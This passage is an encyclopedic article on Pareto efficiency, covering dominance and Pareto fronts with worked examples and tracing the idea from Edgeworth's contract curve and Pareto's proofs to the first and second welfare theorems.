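# Pareto efficiency: from welfare economics to multi-criteria decisions in computing

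## What Pareto efficiency means: dominance, the Pareto front and an example

Pareto efficiency is a test for judging outcomes in more than one respect at once. An outcome passes if no feasible alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The test is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who wanted to judge whole economies without weighing one person's satisfaction against another's. Economists still use it for that purpose. Mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists later applied it to decisions with conflicting goals, such as low price and high speed when choosing a car.

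Many outcomes usually pass the test, and it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. People in all these fields have had to deal with this large limitation. Much of the theory that grew out of Pareto's idea concerns what to add to the test so that somebody can choose one outcome.

Pareto efficiency is different from the Pareto distribution, a statistical curve that Pareto fitted to incomes, and from the 80/20 rule, the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of the effects.

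### Dominance and efficiency

The test for Pareto efficiency compares options two at a time. An option is anything a person or society could choose, such as a car or a tax system. A criterion, often called an objective, is one respect in which people score the options. Larger scores are better here, so we put a minus sign in front of numbers that are better when smaller, such as prices.

Write fᵢ(x) for the score of option x on criterion i. Option x *dominates* option y if

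- fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every criterion i, and
- fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one criterion j.

Option x *dominates* option y if x is at least as good as y on every criterion and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible option dominates it, where a feasible option is one that the available resources, technology and rules allow. Other texts call such an option Pareto optimal, nondominated, noninferior or admissible. "Optimal" is slightly misleading, because there is seldom a single best option. A move from an option to one that dominates it is a *Pareto improvement*. In economics, where each criterion is one person's welfare, a Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off.

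Suppose a developer has six versions of a program and has scored each of them from 0 to 10 for speed and for accuracy.

| Version | Speed | Accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | none |
| B | 4 | 7 | none |
| C | 5 | 5 | none |
| D | 8 | 4 | none |
| E | 9 | 1 | none |
| F | 3 | 6 | B |

B dominates F because it is faster (4 against 3) and more accurate (7 against 6). No other version in the table dominates anything. Speed rises and accuracy falls from A to E, so in any pair of these five the faster version is less accurate, and neither dominates the other. F doesn't dominate any of them either, because A and B are more accurate than F, and C, D and E are faster. So A, B, C, D and E are efficient, and F is not.

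The *Pareto set* is the set of all efficient options, here the five programs A to E. The *Pareto front* is the set of their scores, here the five points (1, 9), (4, 7), (5, 5), (8, 4) and (9, 1). *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, though many writers use the terms loosely. On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the front runs from the upper left to the lower right, and F lies below and to the left of B.

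The distinction matters because people choose options, while dominance depends only on scores. If the developer wrote a seventh program that also scored (5, 5), the Pareto set would grow to six programs, but the front would still have five points. In engineering, the set and the front can look very different, because an option may be a list of a wing's dimensions and its scores may come from a computer simulation of the airflow around it.

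Mathematical work often uses a looser test. An option is *weakly efficient* if no feasible option is better on every criterion. Every efficient option is also weakly efficient, because anything better on every criterion would dominate it. *An accelerated primal-dual flow for linearly constrained multiobjective optimization* (2025) notes that a weakly efficient option is not always efficient. Suppose we add a version with scores (9, 0). It is inefficient because E is equally fast and more accurate. But it is weakly efficient, because nothing in the table is faster. A developer who looked only at speed could easily choose it. F is not even weakly efficient, since B is better on both criteria.

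### Why dominance leaves most pairs unranked

The relation "at least as good on every criterion" is a *partial order* on lists of scores. Any list is at least as good as itself. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Two lists that are each at least as good as the other must be identical. But a partial order can leave two lists unranked, whereas of any two numbers, one is always at least as large as the other. The six programs form fifteen pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them, B over F.

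The other fourteen pairs are *incomparable*, meaning that neither program dominates the other. This doesn't make them equally good, since that would also be a comparison. Dominance doesn't rank A against E, but a developer might care a great deal which of the two goes to customers.

An efficient option is not necessarily better than every inefficient one. A is efficient and F is inefficient, yet A does not dominate F, because F is faster. A developer whose users will not accept a speed below 3 would prefer F to A, and B to either. The same applies to policies. Even if a reform is efficient and present arrangements are not, the reform may not be better than they are.

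A weaker claim does hold when the number of options is finite, namely that every inefficient option is dominated by at least one efficient option. We can find such an option by starting at the inefficient one and repeatedly moving to an option that dominates the current one, until none does. Each move raises the total of the scores, so the path can never return to an earlier option and must eventually stop. It can only stop at an efficient option, which dominates the starting point because dominance carries over from one step to the next. For F, the path is a single step to B.

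The argument can fail when there are infinitely many options. If speed were the only criterion and programs could reach any speed below 10 but not 10, every program would be slower than some other program, so none would be efficient. Mathematicians usually rule this out by assuming that the set of feasible scores is bounded and includes its boundary.

Efficiency also depends on which options are on the table and which criteria count. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of lecture notes from Leiden University, illustrate this with four cars:

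| Car | Price (thousand euros) | Top speed (km/h) | Length (m) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VW Beetle | 3 | 120 | 3.5 | red |
| BMW | 50 | 210 | 3.5 | silver |
| Lincoln | 60 | 130 | 8 | white |
| Ferrari | 100 | 232 | 5 | red |

For a buyer who wants a low price and a high speed, the BMW dominates the Lincoln, and all four cars except the Lincoln are efficient. If the buyer also wants a long car, all four are efficient, because the Lincoln is the longest and so no other car dominates it. If the buyer instead compares the cars on price and speed alone but refuses a silver one, the BMW is ruled out and the Lincoln becomes efficient, even though the Lincoln itself has not changed.

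Adding criteria will not usually shorten a buyer's list of efficient options, and it tends to make the choice among them harder. If each of two options is better than the other on some criterion, that stays true however many criteria the buyer adds. A new criterion can remove an efficient option only if another option tied with it on every earlier criterion. Without such ties, a new criterion either leaves the Pareto set unchanged or enlarges it.

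### People as criteria, goals as criteria

The definition leaves open what counts as a criterion. In welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates outcomes and policies, each criterion is one person's welfare. In decision analysis, which helps people choose among options, each criterion is one of a single decision-maker's aims. The two settings are similar enough in form that methods from one can be used in the other. For example, *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) treats the ranking on each criterion as one voter's preferences and combines the rankings using voting rules.

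The table of six programs can also describe six policies, A to F, with the first number as Ann's welfare and the second as Bob's. B still dominates F, so switching from F to B makes both Ann and Bob better off. The five policies other than F are still efficient.

The difference appears in a choice between, say, B (4, 7) and D (8, 4). Moving from B to D gains the developer four points of speed and loses three of accuracy. Deciding whether that is worthwhile may be hard, but it depends only on the developer's own preferences, and only the developer needs to decide. *The majority preference relation based on cone preference relations* (2019) sets out the reasoning for a single chooser. If the chooser wants more of each criterion when the others stay constant, then, given some further axioms of reasonable choice, the best option lies in the Pareto set. Narrowing the choice further requires more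 information about the chooser, such as how large a loss on a less important criterion they would accept for a given gain on a more important one.

Ann prefers D and Bob prefers B, so to choose between the two policies, somebody has to judge whether Ann's gain from D is larger or smaller than Bob's loss. Economists call such a judgement an *interpersonal comparison*. Ann's gain of four can be compared with Bob's loss of three only if the two scales share a unit. Multiplying all Bob's scores by ten would raise his loss to thirty without changing his preferences.

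Dominance does not have this problem. B dominates F whether Bob's scores are 7 and 6 or 70 and 60, or any other numbers in the same order. The test therefore needs no interpersonal comparisons, but for the same reason it is of little help when interests conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, a group of economists gave up such comparisons around 1940 and were left with only the Pareto principle, which generally could not rank public policies because most of them hurt some group for the benefit of another.

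The contrast between people and goals is less sharp when a decision has more than one chooser, as government decisions usually do. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual that the UK government published in 2009, has a "decision-making team" look for dominated options and drop them. It also suggests asking whether a dominated option has some advantage that the criteria have missed. (F might be the only version that runs on old phones.) The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, divides the work between two groups. Subject experts report how well each option performs, using evidence where possible and setting aside their own preferences. "Decision stakeholders" then supply the preferences. If they cannot agree, the guide suggests representing the variation in the model and its results. The choice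 between speed and accuracy is then partly a choice about whose preferences should count for more.

### Efficiency and fairness

Ann and Bob have a cake with ten slices, and each of them always wants more. Every division that uses up the whole cake is efficient, whether they get five slices each or Ann gets all ten, because the only way to give one of them more is to take from the other. Giving them four slices each and throwing two away is inefficient, since five each dominates it. But giving Ann all ten does not dominate four each, because Bob is worse off. As with A and F, one option is efficient and the other is not, yet neither dominates the other.

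Giving one person everything is not always Pareto efficient. Suppose there are four apples and four oranges, and Ann cares only about apples and Bob only about oranges. If we count only the fruit each person wants, giving everything to Ann scores (4, 0). Giving Bob the oranges instead scores (4, 4), which is a Pareto improvement. The first division was still weakly efficient, because Ann already had all the apples and could not be made better off.

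A strictly equal division can also be Pareto inefficient. If Ann and Bob each get two apples and two oranges, they score (2, 2), but swapping the fruit they do not want moves them to (4, 4). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that giving everyone the same bundle of goods is usually inefficient, because people's tastes differ.

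## Edgeworth and Pareto, 1881 to 1913

Twenty-five years before Pareto gave his best-known definition of efficiency, Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1845–1926) published almost the same condition in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), a short and famously obscure book on exchange and ethics. Edgeworth, later a professor at Oxford, wanted to know where two people bargaining over a trade will stop, and was not trying to judge whole economies.

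### Edgeworth's contract curve

Suppose two traders exchange an amount of one good for an amount of another. Edgeworth looked for deals that no small change could improve for both traders. Creedy (1979), in *Edgeworth's Contribution to the Theory of Exchange*, quotes his condition that "in whatever direction we take an infinitely small step", one trader's satisfaction must fall when the other's rises. Edgeworth called the set of all such deals the *contract curve*.

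To find it he introduced the line of indifference, now usually called an *indifference curve*, which joins deals that a trader finds equally good. From any deal, A will agree to move only to one side of A's line, and B only to one side of B's. If the two lines cross, some directions suit both traders and they go on bargaining. They stop where the lines touch without crossing and each wants to move the opposite way from the other. At such a point the two lines have the same slope, so

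(∂U_A/∂x)(∂U_B/∂y) − (∂U_A/∂y)(∂U_B/∂x) = 0,

where ∂U_A/∂x is the rate at which A's satisfaction changes as x grows and y stays constant. The equation is necessary but not sufficient, because it also holds where both traders want to move the same way, and there they would simply move. Modern textbooks express the condition through rates of substitution: the amount of one good that a trader would give up for a little more of the other must be the same for both traders. As Creedy points out, Edgeworth did not use that concept in 1881.

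Edgeworth knew that mutual consent did not settle the bargain. It gives one equation for two unknowns, so a curve of deals satisfies it, and the traders' interests conflict all along that curve. He thought that "competition or ethical motives" would have to supply the missing condition.

### Bread and wine

Ann has eight loaves and two bottles of wine, and Bob has two loaves and eight bottles. Each person's satisfaction is the number of loaves times the number of bottles, so both start at 16. A bottle is worth four loaves to Ann, who has little wine, but only a quarter of a loaf to Bob. If Ann gives Bob one loaf for one bottle, she has seven loaves and three bottles, he has three loaves and seven bottles, and both rise to 21.

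If Ann ends up with a loaves and b bottles, Bob has 10 − a loaves and 10 − b bottles. A bottle is worth a/b loaves to Ann and (10 − a)/(10 − b) loaves to Bob. These rates are equal exactly when a = b. The contract curve is therefore the diagonal, the set of splits in which Ann has as many loaves as bottles.

Comparing rates only deals with small swaps, but square roots can deal with swaps of any size. The square root of a product is never larger than the average of the two numbers, and it equals the average only when the numbers are the same. Hence

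√(ab) + √((10 − a)(10 − b)) ≤ (a + b)/2 + (20 − a − b)/2 = 10.

The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 10 on the diagonal. A Pareto improvement on a diagonal split would raise it above 10, so none is possible. Off the diagonal, the left-hand side is below 10 and a Pareto improvement is always possible. Giving Ann √(ab) of each good leaves her as satisfied as before, and Bob values what remains more than what he had.

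Ann or Bob would refuse some of the efficient splits. Giving Ann one loaf and one bottle is efficient, but she would rather keep what she brought. She needs at least 16, which she gets from (4, 4). Bob also needs 16, which he gets when Ann has (6, 6). So both accept the efficient deals that give Ann anything from (4, 4) to (6, 6).

A competitive market leads to one of them. Suppose Ann and Bob each take the price as given and buy what they like best. Given their tastes, each spends half of their wealth on bread and half on wine. If a loaf costs one bottle, each holding is worth ten bottles, so both want five loaves and five bottles, and there is exactly enough for both. If a loaf cost two bottles, Ann would want nine bottles and Bob six, but there are only ten. *Determinacy Restored*, a page on the HET Website about the history of economic thought, explains that the competitive outcome falls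 within the acceptable part of the contract curve because both traders' indifference curves touch there.

Edgeworth brought in more traders rather than assume a single price, and let them abandon one deal for a better one, which he called recontracting. If a second Ann and a second Bob join, identical to the first pair, and both Anns have (6, 6) and both Bobs have (4, 4), one Ann can leave the other Ann out and trade with both Bobs. These three started with twelve loaves and eighteen bottles between them. If Ann takes 5 loaves and 7.5 bottles, and each Bob takes 3.5 loaves and 5.25 bottles, her satisfaction rises from 36 to 37.5 and each Bob's from 16 to about 18.4, so the (6, 6) deal cannot last. With two traders of each type, the surviving deals give each Ann between about (4.7, 4.7) and (5.3, 5.3), and as more pairs join, the range narrows toward (5, 5).

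Competition thus picks one of many efficient outcomes, but which one depends on what people owned at the start. If Ann had arrived with nine loaves and nine bottles and Bob with one of each, they would have had no reason to trade, and each would have kept what they brought.

### Pareto's first attempts, 1894 to 1897

Pareto came to the subject through politics. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto Optimality in the Work of Pareto*, describes him as a committed supporter of free trade who hoped to use pure economics to prove that a liberal economy was better than one with a large role for the state. Léon Walras, his predecessor in the chair at Lausanne, had already argued that free competition gives the greatest satisfaction. But Walras took the methods of production as fixed, and Pareto wanted to let them vary.

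Economists of the time called satisfaction "utility". In his *Cours d'économie politique* (1896–97), Pareto introduced the word *ophelimity* for a thing's capacity to satisfy a person's need or desire, and kept "utility" for its capacity to do good, for instance to someone's health. Cigarettes have ophelimity for a smoker even though they damage the lungs.

His first proof appeared in July 1894, in an article that came out in English in 2008 as *The Maximum of Utility Given by Free Competition*. It concerns production coefficients, the amounts of labour, land and other inputs that go into one unit of a good. The argument has three stages:

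- Competing firms choose the coefficients that make each good as cheap as possible. At that point, using slightly more of one input saves other inputs of exactly the same value.
- Pareto converts everyone's satisfaction into amounts of a single good. If a kilogram of meat exchanges for two of wheat, someone who eats a kilogram of each enjoys the equivalent of three kilograms of wheat. He adds these amounts up over all consumers and subtracts, in the same units, what people give up in order to produce. Society does best when the difference is greatest.
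- He then shows that a small change in the coefficients raises this difference by the quantity produced times the saving in cost per unit. When firms have already cut unit costs as far as they will go, no saving remains, so the coefficients that competition selects are also the best ones for society.

Pareto thought that liberals and socialists could both accept this, because it concerned how to produce goods and not who should get them. In an example from the article, retold by Mornati, free competition gives a total of 100, of which a man named Caius gets 10 and the others share 90. Suppose the state wants Caius to have 20. If it changes the methods of production to achieve this, the total may fall to 80, which leaves 60 for the others. If it leaves production alone and transfers 10 to Caius, the others keep 80. On these figures, redistributing directly is better than interfering with production.

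The example adds Caius's satisfaction to other people's, as does the proof. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions are different kinds of quantity and cannot be summed. Pareto accepted the objection and added a second proof to the same article.

The new proof splits one person's change in satisfaction into two factors, φ × λ. The factor λ is the change in what the person consumes, valued at market prices and measured in a good such as wheat. The factor φ is the satisfaction the person gets from a little more wheat. Nobody can compare one person's φ with another's, but φ is always positive, so the sign of λ shows whether the person gains or loses. The λs can be added across people because they are all amounts of wheat.

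If every λ is positive, everybody gains and the change should go ahead. Usually some are positive and some negative. Suppose a new way of baking is worth 5 kilograms of wheat to Ann and 1 to a third person, Carl, but leaves Bob worse off by 4. The sum is +2, so Ann and Carl could give Bob 4 kilograms and have 2 left over. Pareto observed that gainers can compensate losers as long as the sum of the λs is positive, and he put the maximum for society at the point where the sum reaches zero.

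This avoids an interpersonal comparison only if Ann and Carl actually compensate Bob, in which case nobody loses and the new method is a Pareto improvement. Otherwise Bob is worse off, and anyone who approves of the change because the sum is positive has in effect decided that a kilogram matters equally whoever gets it. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks faced the same difficulty when they proposed a compensation test in 1939.

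Walras called the article "illuminating" but told Pareto that he had already proved the result himself. Pareto answered that Walras's proof covered only fixed coefficients. He gave a tidier version of his own in the *Cours*. A small gain worth dλ in gold raises a person's ophelimity by dU = μ dλ, where μ is the ophelimity of a little more gold to that person. The maximum comes where all individuals' dλs sum to zero, and the coefficients of free competition produce it. Pareto remarked that a future socialist state with the same aim would have to look for the same point. He also denied that the economies of his day used these coefficients, so the theorem was not a defence of existing arrangements.

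Although Pareto insisted that different people's ophelimities cannot be compared, he thought in the *Cours* that one could in practice compare those of people who differ little from an average person. In the encyclopedia entry *Pareto Optimum*, Mornati finds this insistence on incomparability hard to reconcile with Pareto's general view that every science, including economics, is a science of averages.

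### Wicksell's objection

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1897 that people might get more total satisfaction by trading at a price other than the competitive one. Suppose a trader receives x units of one good and pays for them in another. If the price rises by a small amount Δp, the trader's satisfaction changes by −m·x·Δp, where m is the satisfaction the trader gets from a little more of the good used as payment. For a seller x is negative, so the seller gains. Purchases and sales cancel out across all traders, but m differs from trader to trader, so the price change generally alters their total satisfaction.

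In the bread-and-wine market, Ann sells Bob three loaves for three bottles. Suppose a law raises the price to 1.1 bottles a loaf and they still trade three loaves. Ann ends up with 5 loaves and 5.3 bottles, worth 26.5 to her, and Bob with 5 loaves and 4.7 bottles, worth 23.5 to him. Her gain of 1.5 equals his loss. This is the special case in which Wicksell agreed that the total does not change, since both own the same amounts and have the same m.

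But if we double Ann's scale, which leaves her preferences unchanged, her gain becomes 3 and the higher price raises the total by 1.5. If we double Bob's scale instead, the higher price lowers the total and a price of 0.9 raises it. Wicksell's objection therefore requires a correct common scale for Ann and Bob. Mornati notes that Wicksell did not address comparability, and that Pareto seems not to have known of the criticism.

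According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Wicksell also accused Pareto of confusing an efficient outcome with the best one for society. There are infinitely many efficient outcomes, and nothing guarantees that the competitive one is the best. Wicksell thought it "almost self-evident" that free competition reached a maximum in Pareto's sense, but said the result was not necessarily satisfactory for society. This criticism does not depend on interpersonal comparisons, and Pareto later accepted it in effect.

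### The dispute with Scorza, 1902 to 1903

In August 1902 the Italian mathematician Gaetano Scorza reviewed a paper by the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel and endorsed its attack on Walras and Pareto. Scorza complained that economic writers start from the fact that each trader buys whatever is best for them at the going prices, and conclude that free competition gives everyone the greatest possible ophelimity. But this only shows that each trader does as well as those prices allow, which is also true of a monopolist's customers.

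Pareto replied in November, comparing his critics to Don Quixote fighting imaginary giants. Mornati finds in this reply the first formal statement of Pareto's final criterion. Let dΦ₁, dΦ₂ and so on be the small changes in each person's total ophelimity, and let φ₁ₐ, φ₂ₐ and so on be the ophelimity that each gets from a little more of some good a. The position is a maximum if, for small feasible changes,

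dΦ₁/φ₁ₐ + dΦ₂/φ₂ₐ + … = 0.

Every φ is positive, so if some people gain, others must lose. The division also cancels each person's private scale. If Ann and Bob are at (5, 5) and Bob hands over a tenth of a loaf and a tenth of a bottle, Ann gains about 1 unit of satisfaction. An extra loaf is worth 5 units to her, so her gain is worth about 0.2 loaves, and Bob's loss is the same size. Doubling Bob's scale doubles both his loss and the satisfaction he gets from an extra loaf, so the ratio stays the same. At the starting point, swapping a tenth of a loaf for a tenth of a bottle is worth about 0.3 loaves to Ann and about 0.075 to Bob. The sum is positive, so they are not yet at a maximum.

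Every point on the contract curve meets the criterion. Pareto concluded from this that free competition leads to one of many maxima, and that suitably chosen regulations could lead to one too. Even a tyrant could reach one by forcing traders to make the deals that competition would have produced.

Pareto also made the stronger claim that if people leave a competitive position for another, however distant, at least some of them must lose. Scorza answered in 1903, in *A proposito del massimo di ofelimità dato dalla libera concorrenza*, that Pareto had not proved this. Pareto had drawn a straight path between the two positions and applied his result about small changes to the first step. But that result covers only positions in which every trader's purchases and sales balance at the going prices. When prices and quantities both change in a straight line, their products do not change in a straight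 line, so the traders' accounts fail to balance along the path. Scorza gave his own proof for positions that are "abbastanza prossime", close enough together.

He then argued that no proof of the larger claim was possible without further assumptions. Suppose a market has two equilibria, A and B, both on the contract curve, and both traders are better off at A. Then moving from B to a point near A benefits both, although B satisfies all of Pareto's equations.

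Scorza was right about the proof, but his example cannot occur under the assumptions that economists now usually make. The modern first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive outcomes are Pareto efficient, rules it out when each trader wants more and has chosen the best bundle they can afford. Pareto's equations express a weaker condition, which holds wherever a trader's indifference curve is tangent to the budget line. If the curve is concave to the origin, the trader may have a much better choice elsewhere on the line. Scorza had found an assumption that Pareto needed but had not stated. McLure (2000), in *The Pareto‐Scorza Polemic on Collective Economic Welfare*, rejects the received view that the two men wrote at cross-purposes, and finds no sign in Pareto's later work that he came to agree with Scorza.

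### The definition of 1906

Pareto gave his best-known definition in the *Manuale di economia politica* (1906). Under this definition, the members of a community enjoy maximum ophelimity in a position when it is impossible to move "very slightly" from it in a way that raises everyone's ophelimity or lowers everyone's. Any small move must please some people and displease others. Ehrgott (2012) prints the definition in Italian and English in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*.

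Under the modern definition, an option is Pareto efficient if *no* feasible option, near or far, dominates it. Suppose Ann and Bob must agree on a place for a bridge. Near the old ford, moving the bridge upstream always brings it closer to Ann's house and further from Bob's, so the ford is a maximum in the sense of 1906. But if both would prefer a site ten kilometres downstream, where the main road meets the river, the ford isn't Pareto efficient. The two definitions agree in the bread-and-wine example because the argument from square roots covers moves of every size.

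Pareto probably took the small movements from mechanics, since his engineering dissertation was on the equilibrium of solid bodies. Engineers test an equilibrium by imagining slight "virtual" movements that the constraints permit but that do not actually happen. Pareto borrowed the term in *The New Theories of Economics*, where he answered critics of the *Cours*, and said that one task of economics was to find which of these movements lead to the greatest welfare.

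The 1906 wording is also slightly wrong if read literally. If Ann and Bob start at (5, 5) and Ann swaps a tenth of a bottle for a tenth of a loaf, she has (5.1, 4.9) and he has (4.9, 5.1). Both have fallen from 25 to 24.99, so a very small movement has displeased everybody. The definition works only if we treat changes this small as zero, as calculus does. Scorza had already objected that Pareto could not exclude the case in which all the changes are zero, and the mathematical appendix to the French edition, the *Manuel*, allows for this case.

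In the *Manuel* Pareto also asked which prices lead to a maximum. He required that a producer's total revenue equal its total cost, and that the price of each unit equal the cost of making one more. These conditions conflict when fixed costs are large. Suppose a waterworks costs 1,000 a year to keep open, plus 1 for every barrel it delivers. At a price of 1 it cannot recover the 1,000. If it charges 3 and sells 500 barrels it breaks even, but a household that values a barrel at 2 goes without, although supplying it would cost only 1. Pareto's solution was to charge every customer a fixed fee and then sell each barrel at 1. He believed that a collectivist economy could do this and private firms could not. His claim about private firms looks too strong today, when many of them charge both a subscription and a price per unit.

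Pareto had set out to prove that free competition was superior, but he concluded that pure economics cannot establish whether private property with free competition or collectivism is the better way to reach maximum ophelimity. He had made a related criticism of Walras, whose theorem assumed private property and so could not be an argument for it. In a letter of 1907, which the encyclopedia entry *Pareto, Vilfredo* quotes, Pareto described his earlier reasoning as "an attempt to give logical clothing to beliefs" that were really emotional.

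Historians disagree about when Pareto reached the first welfare theorem. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, dates it to 1906, while Mornati follows it through versions of 1894, 1896–97 and 1902. The date depends largely on what counts as the theorem. The first proof of 1894 relied on a sum of satisfactions, which the modern theorem does not use, and the criterion that replaced the sum took its final form only in 1902. Pareto wrote of a "maximum of ophelimity", and Ehrgott traces the term "Pareto 'optimum'" to a 1950 book by the economist Ian Little.

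### Government weights, 1913

By this time Pareto had a criterion that a whole curve of outcomes satisfied, but no economic reason to prefer one of them to another. In a short article of 1913 he looked for one in sociology. He argued that citizens and governments compare people's satisfactions all the time, even if economists cannot.

In his scheme each citizen first gives everyone, themselves included, a positive weight. A humanitarian might give high weights to himself and to criminals and a low one to their victims. The government then weights the citizens' opinions with some objective end in view, such as the prosperity of the community. If it thinks that prosperity requires punishing criminals, it gives the opinions of humanitarians and criminals a low weight and those of victims a high one. Multiplying the two sets of weights and adding up gives each person a single number, M, and the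 government should stop where

M₁δΦ₁ + M₂δΦ₂ + … = 0,

where δΦ₁, δΦ₂ and so on are the small changes in each person's satisfaction. If it went further, Pareto wrote, it would contradict itself by sacrificing people whom it had not meant to sacrifice.

Suppose Ann and Bob each count their own satisfaction twice as heavily as the other's. If the government gives both opinions a weight of 1, Ann's number is 2 + 1 = 3 and Bob's is 1 + 2 = 3. If it gives Ann's opinion a weight of 4 and Bob's a weight of 1, Ann's number is 4×2 + 1×1 = 9 and Bob's is 4×1 + 1×2 = 6. To find the resulting split, we measure satisfaction by the logarithm of loaves times bottles, which ranks bundles just as the product does. On the diagonal, the condition then requires the ratio of Ann's loaves to Bob's to equal the ratio of their numbers. Equal numbers give each of them five loaves and five bottles, while 9 and 6 give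 Ann six of each and Bob four of each.

The government's judgement selects one outcome from the efficient ones, which dominance cannot rank. Pareto regarded this choice as outside economics, though Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson later pursued a similar idea under the name of social welfare functions. In an encyclopedia entry, Mornati calls the government's comparison arbitrary, and the equation does not determine which weights a government should choose.

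The weights also mean little without the scale used to measure satisfaction. If we measure satisfaction by the product itself, the weights 9 and 6 satisfy the same equation where Ann has (4, 4) and Bob has (6, 6), so the person with the larger weight gets less. The weighted total there is 9×16 + 6×36 = 360, the lowest on the diagonal, compared with 420 where Ann has (6, 6). Pareto's equation holds at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so the government has to choose how to measure satisfaction and then check which of the two it has found.

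## Welfare theorems and compensation tests, 1908 to 1950

For a generation after the *Manuale*, most English-speaking economists saw little need for Pareto's test, because they were willing to compare different people's satisfaction. Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who led the subject at Cambridge, assumed that rich and poor people have much the same capacity for satisfaction, and that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. On these assumptions, moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* calls this case for a progressive income tax the favourite demonstration of the "old welfare economics".

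In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, attacked the practice of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Ann's choices may show that her hundredth pound matters less to her than her tenth, but they cannot show whether it matters less to her than Bob's tenth pound does to him. Robbins called such comparisons between people empirically meaningless, as Blaug (2007) recounts in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*.

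Until Parliament repealed them in 1846, Britain's Corn Laws kept bread expensive and farm rents high by taxing imported grain. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Robbins replied that year, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that their differences had very slight practical implications. But if he was right about comparing utility between people, economists seemed unable to recommend even free trade.

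John Hicks had recently come close to accepting that conclusion, but found it "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept". Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could use his own thermometer instead, but he would then be acting as a prophet or social reformer. He could average the readings, but he had no good reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones. Hicks returned to Pareto's approach and proposed looking for changes that raise some readings and lower none.

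Economists then asked what Pareto's test could establish about markets by itself, and whether they could extend it to reforms that hurt somebody. Work on the first question led to two theorems.

### The first welfare theorem

The *first welfare theorem* is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. For an economy in which people only exchange goods, it needs these assumptions:

- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is large enough to influence them.
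- Each person cares only about their own bundle of goods, and buys the one they like best among those they can afford.
- Whatever people have, they would like a little more of something.
- Every good that matters to anyone has a market, and in each market supply equals demand.

To prove the theorem, let p be the list of equilibrium prices, xᵢ the bundle that person i buys, and p·xᵢ its cost. Suppose that another feasible allocation, which gives each person yᵢ, dominates the equilibrium.

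1. Anyone who prefers yᵢ to xᵢ could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it. So p·yᵢ > p·xᵢ for at least one person.
2. For anyone who finds the two bundles equally good, p·yᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ. If yᵢ were cheaper, they could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and ended up better off than with xᵢ.
3. Adding over everyone, the new bundles cost more than the old ones. The old ones cost exactly as much as the economy's total endowment, because people who always want more spend everything they have. So the new bundles cost more than the total endowment.
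4. But the new bundles have to come out of that endowment, so at prices that are never negative they cannot cost more than it does. The dominating allocation therefore cannot exist.

In the bread-and-wine market, a loaf costs one bottle, so the ten loaves and ten bottles are worth 20 in total. At equilibrium, Ann and Bob each buy five loaves and five bottles for 10. Ann would prefer four loaves and seven bottles, which would raise her satisfaction from 25 to 28, but they cost 11. Any split that made one of them better off without hurting the other would cost more than 20, so it would require more goods than the market has.

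The proof does not compare Ann's satisfaction with Bob's. It also does not require the change to be small, so it avoids the gap that Scorza found in Pareto's argument.

With production, the total supply of goods is no longer fixed. But competitive firms maximise their profits at the going prices, so no other production plan would be worth more. Allan Feldman proves a version of this result for firms alone in *Welfare Economics* (1987), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. A plan that yielded more of some output or used less of some input, and was no worse in any other respect, would be worth more at positive prices. At least one firm could then have made a larger profit, which contradicts the assumption that all firms maximise profits.

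The proof also shows where the theorem can fail. If Ann's drinking keeps Bob awake, he might prefer a split that gives him a cheaper bundle and her less wine. Step 1 then fails, because he could already afford that bundle, but buying it would not make her drink less. Pigou had stressed such effects on other people, and Hicks thought they raised some of the gravest questions about the individual and society. Hicks added two exceptions that he thought economists appreciated less. Producers match their costs to the prices they expect, so if they guess wrongly, the outcome will be inefficient even under perfect competition. And producers who dislike risk demand a premium for bearing it, so risky industries produce too little.

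### The second welfare theorem

The *second welfare theorem* is a converse of the first. Under suitable assumptions, almost any efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if a government first redistributes what people own.

The most important extra assumption is *convexity*. Tastes are convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is never worse than either. If Ann likes eight loaves and two bottles as much as two loaves and eight bottles, she must like five of each at least as much. Technology is convex if firms can always mix two feasible production plans in any proportion, which rules out economies of scale.

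Convexity makes it possible to find prices that support an efficient outcome. Consider every total supply of goods that could make everybody better off. Because the outcome is efficient, the actual supply is not one of these. When tastes are convex, the set of such supplies has no dents, so we can draw a straight line through the actual supply that leaves the whole set on one side (with more than two goods, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). The slope of the line gives the prices. At those prices, any bundle a person prefers costs at least as much as the one they have, and under mild further conditions it costs more.

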